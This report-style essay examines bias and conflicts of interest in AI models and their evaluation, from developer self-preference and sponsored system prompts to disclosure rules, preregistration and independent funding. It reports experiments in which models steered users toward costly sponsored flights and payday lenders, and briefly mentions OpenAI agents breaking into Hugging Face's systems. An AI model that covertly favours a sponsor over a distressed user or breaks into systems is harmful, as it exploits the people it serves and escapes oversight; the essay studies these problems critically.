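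Anthropic's published guidance for Claude fits more than one of these. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be "quite cautious" about causing the company reputational, legal, political or financial harm. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and Anthropic also writes that it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when helping users. A model could learn to apply the first instruction too broadly and favour Anthropic in ways the company didn't intend.

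General safety training is a less complete explanation, because a model taught to doubt unproven accusations would be gentler on every company, and the calculation would subtract that effect. To explain the remaining favour, the training would have to treat the developer differently from other companies. This could happen innocently if staff corrected false claims about their own company more often because they know it best. Training data could have a similar effect if it contained unusually many of the developer's own announcements.

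A model may also favour whatever it identifies as. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match good and bad words with the names of two AI models. A model with no preference would match good words with each name 50% of the time.

| How GPT-4o was questioned | Choices favouring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Public chat site | 98% |
| Software interface, no identity given | 53% |
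| Software interface, with the instruction that it is ChatGPT | 94% |
| Software interface, with the instruction that it is Gemini | Under 1% |

GPT-4o favoured whichever name it was given, even a rival's. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-4o to prefer Gemini, so a general association between "me" and "good" better explains the preference. The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo. Telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the effect, so mentioning the name wasn't enough.

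Matching words is a very different task from discussing a scandal, but Lehr and colleagues also found the effect when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Repeating *Corporate Loyalty* with false identities could test the link. If Grok became lenient towards OpenAI when told it was ChatGPT, its supposed identity would be the likely cause. Continued leniency towards xAI would more likely come from something it had learned about xAI.

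### Preferences among news sources and brands

Models also have preferences among companies that didn't make them. Khan, Amani and colleagues gave twelve models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different source labels (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). Several models consistently chose certain sources, and the larger models generally had stronger preferences.

For each of 3,855 events, the researchers then used three real articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose right-leaning articles when these were labelled with those outlets' names. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

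A preference for a source can be reasonable. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% for computer vision papers, and a person who knew nothing else about two papers might sensibly do the same. Swapping the labels shows that the name influences the choice, but not whether the influence is excessive.

Khan and colleagues tested whether models prefer the names that appear most often in the right context in their training data. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten open training corpora. The counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News had high counts and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts and high ranks.

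This doesn't rule out training text as the cause. Counting mentions doesn't separate praise from criticism, and the open corpora may differ from the models' actual training text. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences after different fine-tuning. But the result is reason for caution about estimating a brand's influence on a model by counting its mentions, or expecting a company to gain a high rank through volume alone.

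Żatuchin measured brand preferences more directly. He asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 250 questions about five industries, five times each, in February and again in September 2026. The first two ran without web search, so their answers came from training. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one of the 50 brands he tracked appeared in 80% or more of the February answers. The brands' shares hardly changed between the two dates (correlation 0.994).

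Larger companies tended to appear more often, but the relationship was loose. The most frequently named brand was the largest in only two of the five industries. In financial technology, Stripe appeared in 55% of answers and the larger PayPal in 44%. Such differences could reflect quality, fame, placed text or the wording of the questions, and Żatuchin says his data do not establish the cause. He is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, so he has an interest in showing that such measurements are reliable.

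### Sponsors in the hidden instructions

A company that runs a chatbot can make it favour a particular company without changing the model's weights. It can do this with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's question and usually hidden from the user. Addison Wu and colleagues tested this on 23 models, and Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 on ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

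In the main experiment, the model acted as a booking assistant for a website with sponsoring airlines. It could recommend a sponsor's flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable non-sponsored flight for $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. Some of these choices may have had little to do with sponsorship. When the researchers varied the traveller's wealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the expensive flight 10% to 15% of the time for someone with $500 and about 90% of the time for someone with $200,000. The size of the website's commission made almost no difference. Running the same test without sponsors would show how much the sponsorship contributed.

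Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the user's message.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

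The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the most successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, so the table may have added little. The request is still useful for buying a flight, but it would help less in choosing a doctor or a laptop, where the cheapest option may not be the best. It also works only if the model can see the alternatives, and no prompt can make it choose a cheaper flight that the website doesn't list.

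The exception concerned harmful products. The researchers instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and then had a user describe financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions by keyword, so the totals could include warnings against such loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put that error below 2%, but a sample of 30 can't rule out an error of up to about 10%. Even at 10%, the models would have promoted the lenders in the great majority of trials. The researchers tried their protective requests only on flights. They argue that people in financial distress can't shop around, so protection has to come from the model's safety training.

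### Advertisements in and around answers

A user has to suspect a sponsor before asking for a neutral comparison. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested whether people notice advertising that a chatbot works into its answers. Depending on the version they used, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. When the chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon, about half said they hadn't noticed the icon. The chatbot mentioned products almost eight times per conversation, so a single subtle recommendation might be even harder to spot.

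OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says they may appear on the Free and Go plans, usually below the answer, and are clearly labelled and separate from it. The company says that separate systems run the advertisements and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter answers. SE Ranking, a marketing-software company, tested more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found advertisements on 26% of them, always below the answer, according to Search Engine Land.

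Advertising formats are changing quickly. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that can appear while ChatGPT generates an image. A label on a card is easy to check, but a user talking to a sponsored agent also has to remember who is paying for the agent.

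Google put advertisements in the AI Overviews above its search results but had none in its Gemini app as of January, according to Fortune (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that, as of May, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and paid product placements. Meta's official sources disclosed no paid placement within Meta AI's answers.

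Labelling an advertisement doesn't show that the answer above it is independent. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't audit this without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning. A full audit does need that access, but outsiders could test for favour by asking the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising. Suppose ChatGPT names the advertiser in 30% of answers before and 36% after, while mentions of similar companies that don't advertise rise from 30% to 35%. The advertiser's extra gain is one percentage point, which could easily be noise. An extra gain of 15 points would be a good reason to investigate, although the company might have launched a better product or a publicity campaign at the same time.

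### From favour to its cause

A well-run test can show that a model favours a company and roughly how much. Further comparisons can narrow down where the favour comes from.

| Possible source | Comparison |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The same model with and without the chatbot's hidden instructions |
| The model's supposed identity | The same model with a true, false or missing identity |
| Pages retrieved from the web | The same questions with web search on and off |
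| Fine-tuning | The model before and after fine-tuning, if the developer releases both |
| Particular training documents | Two models trained with and without them, which usually only the developer can do |

These comparisons can show where the favour arose, but not who put it there or why. Retrieved pages that praise a brand could come from the brand, its agency or an enthusiastic customer. If the favour appears during fine-tuning, the developer's training caused it, but the developer may not have known about it.

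Finke and Casper recount that in 2025 xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt that blocked sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Questioning Grok could have revealed that such sources were missing from its answers, but only a statement from inside the company confirmed that the cause was a written instruction to leave them out.

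## Disclosure rules and what they achieve

The public learned why Grok was avoiding certain sources because someone at xAI explained it. Disclosure rules are meant to make such openness routine by requiring people to declare their ties before anyone asks. Medical journals have used them for decades, but many of the declarations they get are incomplete, and experiments suggest that even complete ones can mislead.

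### What medical authors declare

Many medical journals use a disclosure form written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Leading journals adopted the first version in 2009, and it already covered stock options, according to The Scientist's *Med journals adopt disclosure rules*. The version introduced in 2021 has 13 items. In the first, authors list all support for the paper itself, including materials and help with writing, however long ago they received it. The other 12 items mainly cover the previous 36 months and include grants, consulting and lecture fees, travel, patents, board seats, shares, gifts and services. Authors name each organisation but don't have to give amounts.

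Other bodies look back over different periods. A framework from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) covers the past 24 months, while *PNAS* asks about the past 48. The UN's climate science panel, IPCC (2024), counts only current interests from which someone could gain directly and materially. A consultant who was last paid 30 months ago would therefore declare the fee to *PNAS* or on the ICMJE form, but not under the AAMC or IPCC rules.

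The rules also differ in who decides what is relevant. Authors using the ICMJE form declare ties to organisations that the paper's content could affect, so they must judge which organisations those are. Under the AAMC framework, they declare everything related to medicine, broadly defined, and leave others to judge what is relevant.

In the United States, outsiders can check doctors' declarations against Open Payments, a government database. Since August 2013, drug and device makers have had to report nearly everything worth more than about $10 that they give a doctor. Because the companies file the reports, a doctor can't keep a payment out of the database by forgetting or hiding it. Voluntary databases are much less complete. In the UK, companies report only about 55% of payments under an individual doctor's name, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What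 to do About it*.

### How often declarations are incomplete

In 2022 Baraldi and colleagues compared Open Payments with the disclosure forms of 118 doctors who had published trials in the leading journals *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* in 2017. Companies had paid 106 of them, and 86 of these (81%) had received at least one payment they hadn't disclosed. The 23 best-paid authors had received $6.3 million and failed to disclose $3.0 million of it. Some doctors may have left out only a small payment, such as a lunch.

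*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* found a similar problem at a meeting of American surgeons. About half of the authors with significant ties did not disclose them properly, and almost half of those who did disclose left out at least one company. The study also reports that most authors were accurate, which is possible because most had no significant ties. For example, if 60 of 1,000 authors had such ties and 30 of them failed to declare them, 97% of all declarations would still be accurate.

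The study describes such checking as extraordinarily labour-intensive. For a related study, *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025) had to look up some authors on Google, LinkedIn and employers' websites to find them in the database. The check is usually impossible for AI benchmarks because no law requires developers to list what they give researchers and evaluators.

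### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. The usual assumption is that people who know about a conflict will trust the advice a little less and so reach roughly the right judgment.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Volunteers saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told some volunteers how their adviser was paid.

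| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the conflict. Their advice was about $7.50 higher than advice from people paid for accuracy, and the volunteers' resulting guesses were about $4 higher, so the volunteers corrected for only about half of the exaggeration. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel free to mislead once they have given a warning.

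Results from later experiments differ on how general this is. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. This offers little reassurance about AI, because evaluators usually compete for the developer's approval, not the reader's.

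Other experiments found that disclosure helped. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to medicine, because the experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A benchmark maker who favours a funder may not realise it, and readers can't easily tell how much bias to correct for.

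Disclosure can also make people trust good work less. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. Physicians were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in more rigorous trials. But they were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial than when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52), and the gap was similar at every level of rigour. At that ratio, if 60% would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about 44% would prescribe it after an identical company trial.

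Some discount is reasonable, because the company may have left failed trials unpublished. But if readers discount all company-funded trials by the same amount, companies have less reason to pay for rigour and authors have a reason to hide who paid. We also can't tell whether the physicians discounted too much, because the drugs were invented and had no true effect to compare with. The coin-jar experiment could measure the error because the jars had a true value.

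Disclosure may also affect the payments themselves. *The Elephant in the Operating Room* reports that mandatory reporting in the US is associated with fewer and smaller payments to doctors, though the cause is hard to establish. The evidence on this is mixed, and earlier databases run by individual states led to very little switching from brand-name drugs to generics.

### What AI conferences and journals require

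NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to declare funding for the work and related financial activities outside it. Under its 2025 template, they do so only in the final version of the paper. This keeps authors anonymous during review, but reviewers then judge a benchmark without knowing who paid for it. ICML, another large conference, only recommends that authors acknowledge their funders. *Nature Machine Intelligence* follows the stricter rules of the Nature journals, which cover shares and any job an author expects to take.

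The table compares what these rules specifically mention. Authors might still report other ties under a general heading.

| Tie | ICMJE form | Nature journals | NeurIPS template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free computing | Under equipment, gifts and services | Under equipment and supplies | No |
| An expected job | No | Yes | No |
| Early access to a model | No | No | No |
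| Shares held by the author's donors | No | No | No |

Early access lets a benchmark maker publish on launch day, when interest is high, but it may lose that advantage after a harsh result. Another gap in disclosure rules is the shares that donors own, which the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, also leaves out.

NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, with stricter rules about documentation. In 2025, the track required authors to host any new dataset and supply a machine-readable description of details such as its licence and file structure. They didn't have to list who had already seen a benchmark's answers, so an author could meet the documentation rules without revealing the kind of access that OpenAI had to FrontierMath.

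### The policy paper

Writing that influences policy is often published outside journals and conferences, so no editor requires a disclosure form. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that highly committal AI policy should require strong evidence of risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which future AI rules might affect.

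The nearest thing to a reply appears to be a disclaimer that the authors added to the article in October 2024, stating that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities and that the article gave their personal views. Readers learn that conflicts may exist, but not which authors have them or with which companies, so they can't judge how serious the conflicts are.

Casper and colleagues are right that the authors should have disclosed these ties, but calling them "conveniently hidden" goes too far, since anyone who looked up the authors could have found several of the roles. The ties don't show that the argument is biased. Twelve of the authors aren't on the list, and the article also called for registering and evaluating AI systems, reporting incidents and looking into transparency requirements, which companies don't always welcome. Still, a lawmaker weighing its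 advice to wait for strong evidence would want to know that some of the authors ran companies that could benefit from waiting. The ICMJE form's questions on shares and leadership roles would have revealed most of these ties.

### The UN panel

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess research for governments. The resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and requires members to keep doing so while they serve. It doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures.

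When the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report in July 2026, it named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, noted that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations by individual members. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

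On 21 September the UN's AI panel published its assessment of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's published statements don't confirm the acknowledgement in that headline. The UN's *FAQ* says only that members must disclose any interests that could create a conflict, and, according to the UN, the Secretary-General had told members that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards". Both statements came before Ahmed's story, so the acknowledgement rests on his reporting.

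Such ties do not seem to have softened the panel's assessment of OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment rather than of the company's oversight, a framing that could suit OpenAI. But in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN, 2026), the panel draws its immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity basics and warns that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules. A panel trying to please OpenAI's investors would probably not have written this.

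Some members' ties are obvious. Joelle Barral, for example, is an executive at Google DeepMind (AFP, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Ties through donors are much harder for readers to find, so publishing the declarations would help most with these. The UN may already be managing such ties well in private. Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) reports that officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed where necessary that a member would stay out of certain decisions.

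Kahl's main concern is that each institution checks only its own appointments. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, also sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. The British government says the board has no role in choosing grants, and Kahl presents his points as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. If experts publicly declared all their roles in one place, outsiders could see how those roles overlap.

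### A declaration for a benchmark

The experiments suggest that a general warning about conflicts of interest doesn't help readers much. A specific fact is more useful because readers can act on it. For example, Epoch could not have checked whether access had helped OpenAI on FrontierMath if it hadn't known which answers OpenAI had.

A benchmark maker could fill in the draft form below at release and update it whenever an answer changes. "None" and "unknown" are acceptable answers, but blanks are not. The second column gives a known problem that an honest answer would have revealed.

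| Declare | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone who paid for or supplied free computing to this benchmark, with amounts and dates | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath |
| 2. Who owns the questions, and who can delay or block publication | OpenAI's ownership of the problems and its control over when Epoch could name it |
| 3. Who outside the team has seen the questions or the answers, and how many of each | OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath answers |
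| 4. What question writers knew about the funder and its access | Epoch's failure to tell most of the mathematicians |
| 5. How many versions of each model were tested, with every score and the settings used | Meta's private Llama 4 variants on Arena |
| 6. Which developers gave early access to models, and on what terms | Arena's private tests of unreleased models |
| 7. The team's jobs, fees and shares in AI companies over the past 36 months, those of close relatives, and any current job talks | The past OpenAI job that METR's checklist didn't mention |
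| 8. What else the maker sells to the developers it tests | Scale AI's sale of training data to companies whose models it tests |
| 9. Owners of the maker, and donors of more than 5% of its income, who hold shares in a tested developer | Lightspeed's stakes in both Arena and Anthropic |
| 10. Date of the last update, and what changed | Meta's stake in Scale, bought after Humanity's Last Exam came out |

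Journalists, researchers or the organisations themselves made several of these facts public, but often not where a reader of the scores would have seen them.

Epoch's contract would have stopped it from answering the first line in November 2024. A conference could refuse any benchmark whose makers have signed away the right to complete the form. It could also ask reviewers to read the declaration only after writing their first assessment, so that they judge the methods before they know who paid.

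Some benchmark makers will still leave things out, as the doctors did. To catch them, outsiders need a second record kept by someone else. AI developers could publish a list of everything they give to benchmark makers and evaluators, including free computing, valued at its normal price. The law would have to require this list, as it does for Open Payments, or the developers with the most to hide could decline to publish one.

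### A declaration for a dataset

A dataset's builder often doesn't know who wrote the text or why, so this form also has to cover what the builder did to find out.

| Declare | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| 1. Who paid for the dataset, who sells it, and whether they also write tests for AI models | Scale AI's two roles |
| 2. Where the text came from, when it was collected, and which large groups of sites refused | The growing share of state-controlled news in FineWeb after independent outlets opted out |
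| 3. Known advertisements and sponsored pages, and whether they were kept | Time's advertisements for AI agents, if a crawler had collected them |
| 4. The share of pages on which anyone can post, and how the builder treated the posts | The route for placed comments that Graf and colleagues measured |
| 5. The largest groups of passages with shared wording, and their earliest known source | Text from Chinese state media in CulturaX |
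| 6. Who wrote or chose training examples about named companies, and who employed them | One possible cause of models' leniency towards their own developers |
| 7. Which benchmarks the builder searched for and removed | Test questions left in the training data |
| 8. What the filters removed, by language and type of source | The loss of Uyghur text if a builder drops state-controlled outlets |

The builder should attach the search method to lines 3 to 5. "No sponsored text found" means little if the builder only searched for the word "sponsored", because the peptide sellers on Reddit would never have used that word. If the builder also planted 100 advertisements in a private copy of the data and the search found 60, a reader would know that the search misses about 40% of advertisements like those.

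## Rules that take decisions away from the funder

Readers can learn from an honest declaration that a developer chose the questions or could veto publication, but the declaration leaves those decisions with the developer. Stronger rules give such decisions to someone else, or require people to make them before they know the results. Medical research has tried most of these rules, and governments have begun to adopt versions of some for AI.

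### Registering a study in advance

In 2000 the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers record a trial's plan in advance. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients.

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). Only the later trials had been registered in advance.

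Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, but other things changed besides registration. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have found the most effective drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternative explanations, such as a change in how often companies co-sponsored the trials, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out all of them.

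Another of their findings makes registration a more plausible cause. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main one afterwards, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost exactly the earlier rate.

Registration works only if someone compares the published paper with the register. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31%) had published a different main outcome from the registered one. They could assess the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of these it favoured a statistically significant result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues later checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had left out registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They sent the journals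 a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of them.

AI evaluators can switch measures too. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rival on ten independent measures. Each measure has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant advantage for the model (at p < 0.05, counting only errors in its favour). The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If the developer has to name one measure beforehand, the chance falls to 2.5%.

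A useful registration for an AI comparison would fix the following:

- the exact versions of the model and its rivals
- the test questions, or the rule for choosing them
- the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts for each model
- the scoring method and the one comparison that will decide the headline result
- a publication date that applies whatever the result

A developer may not want competitors to learn about an unreleased model from a public register. It could instead register a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and publish the plan later. The register would have to number every entry and require developers to eventually publish the plan behind each one. Otherwise a developer could register hashes of 20 different plans and publish only the plan that matched its results.

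A more serious problem is that a developer can quickly run a benchmark in private, look at the score and then register a plan to run it. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because hospitals and patients would know if a drug company ran a five-year trial before registering it. For AI evaluations, registration is therefore convincing only if the tester didn't have the model, or the developer didn't have the questions, when the plan was filed.

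The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies in nine countries and the EU. Its July 2026 guidance, *Best Practice*, calls preregistration best practice for outside evaluators and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluator starts to set up the model for testing. The network doesn't ask evaluators to publish the plan, so readers may be unable to check whether anyone followed it.

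Evaluators also need some freedom to adjust their methods, because a badly chosen prompt can hide what a model can do. The network's solution is to split the test questions. Evaluators try out a few questions by hand, tune their prompts and settings on about 70% to 80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. They must not look at the final questions while tuning.

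Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. On a 500-question test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the evaluator keeps only 125 questions for the final score, the margin doubles to about 7 points. The network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large test can tune on a much smaller share.

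### Keeping conflicted people out of the decision

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, bars companies with a stake in a review's result from paying for it and bars their employees from being authors. Since 2020 it has also required at least two-thirds of a review's authors, including the first and last, to be free of relevant financial conflicts. The two American heart associations that let conflicted experts discuss a recommendation but not vote on it also require the chair and most of the committee to have no relevant ties.

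There is little direct evidence of how much difference such rules make. Peter Lurie and colleagues came close to providing some in 2006, when they studied 221 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. About 28% of the members and voting consultants had disclosed a conflict, but committees almost never excluded anyone. When Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes without the conflicted people, the margin became less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but the majority result never changed.

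The benefit looks small, but the study could count only votes. A respected expert may persuade six colleagues during the discussion, and their votes still count after the expert's is removed. The heart associations' rule has the same weakness. Keeping the expert out of the room would prevent this, but the committee would lose the expert's knowledge.

The loss would be greater in AI, where few people are qualified and many of them have worked at a developer. Suppose 100 people are qualified, and five developers each employed a different 12 of them in the past year. Excluding only recent employees of the developer under test leaves 88 people, while excluding recent employees of any developer leaves 40. If only five of the 100 understand biological weapons, the broader rule might leave two of them to assess every company's models.

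In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) compares the EU's draft rules for AI experts with those of two older EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering five years. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants strict enforcement of AI rules. Even so, he proposes ignoring past ties to developers until August 2028, because few people are qualified. After that, a conflict of interest involving any developer in the previous year would exclude an expert. A tie from one to three years earlier would count only if it was to the developer under evaluation, and wouldn't automatically exclude anyone.

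Uuk would apply two other restrictions from the start. Experts couldn't have current ties to any developer, and they couldn't take a job with one for 12 months after their appointment ended. This order of priority is sensible because a ban on past employees excludes people who already have the skills, whereas a temporary ban on future jobs mainly removes the reason to please a possible employer. However, some good candidates won't accept a short appointment that keeps them out of the industry for a year afterwards.

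Evaluators could also divide the work. A developer's former employee could explain its systems and suggest where to look, while people without ties to the developer decide what to test and write the conclusions.

### Separating the money from the choice of evaluator

A company can pay for research without choosing who does it. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency has paid about half of its core budget, and car and engine makers have paid the rest. An independent board governs the institute, one committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies, and another reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not they suit the sponsors.

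The institute's hardest test came in the 1990s. A Harvard study had found that the death rate in the most polluted of six US cities was 26% higher than in the least polluted, after adjusting for differences such as smoking. The government relied partly on this study when it tightened its limits on fine particles, and industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, which chose an outside team to reanalyse them. Car makers had paid for half the institute's budget, but in 2000 the team reported almost the same result as the original study, which supported stricter rules.

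One case can't show that the institute is always impartial, but it shows that company-funded research can produce results the companies don't like. Pooling company money isn't enough to ensure impartiality, however. The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research also pooled company money and used a scientific board, but it had no government co-funder and the companies kept control of the agenda.

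The best experimental evidence on who should pay comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator on a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accuracy. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

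The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the central pool. Repeat measurements may have mattered as much. An AI fund could also use them by having a second evaluator rerun a random sample of tests.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund for AI assessments. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor millions in consulting fees before it collapsed in 2001.

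The proposed contributions look affordable. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of $200 million a year, which is four times the largest contribution in the proposal. It is less clear whether developers would let someone else decide how to spend the money.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. This is practical, but the forum is the developers' own industry body. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "in appropriate contexts", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate. A fund modelled on the Health Effects Institute would need a government as co-funder, or at least directors whom the developers couldn't appoint or remove. It also shouldn't choose assessors by how many evaluations they have published, since developers decide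 who gets the access needed to publish. The public funder in Holman and Bruner's simulation made a similar mistake.

A voluntary fund also can't give assessors access to a model, so it leaves developers with one of their main ways to influence evaluators.

### The right to publish and to see the raw data

In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they wouldn't publish studies if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold the results. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency began releasing the detailed trial reports companies had submitted to it, and it later began publishing them online. These reports can run to thousands of pages and contain far more than a journal article.

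Researchers with access to such material have overturned some results. In 2001 a journal article described the antidepressant paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents. After a lawsuit, the drug's maker had to post the full trial reports, and it later gave outside researchers access to data on individual patients. In 2015 those researchers reported that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and caused more harm.

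How often this would happen is uncertain. In 2014 Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues found 37 published reanalyses of trial data, 13 of which (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original article. But a reanalysis that confirms the original is harder to publish, so the share among all reanalyses is probably lower. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent researchers, which suggests that few people use the data even when they can get them.

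The closest thing to raw trial data in an AI evaluation is the full log of every prompt, answer and grade, together with the settings. The international network recommends keeping all of these. With the logs, another evaluator can find answers that the grader marked wrongly, or use a different measure. Publishing the logs of a private test would leak its questions, so it would be better to show the logs to a second evaluator in confidence.

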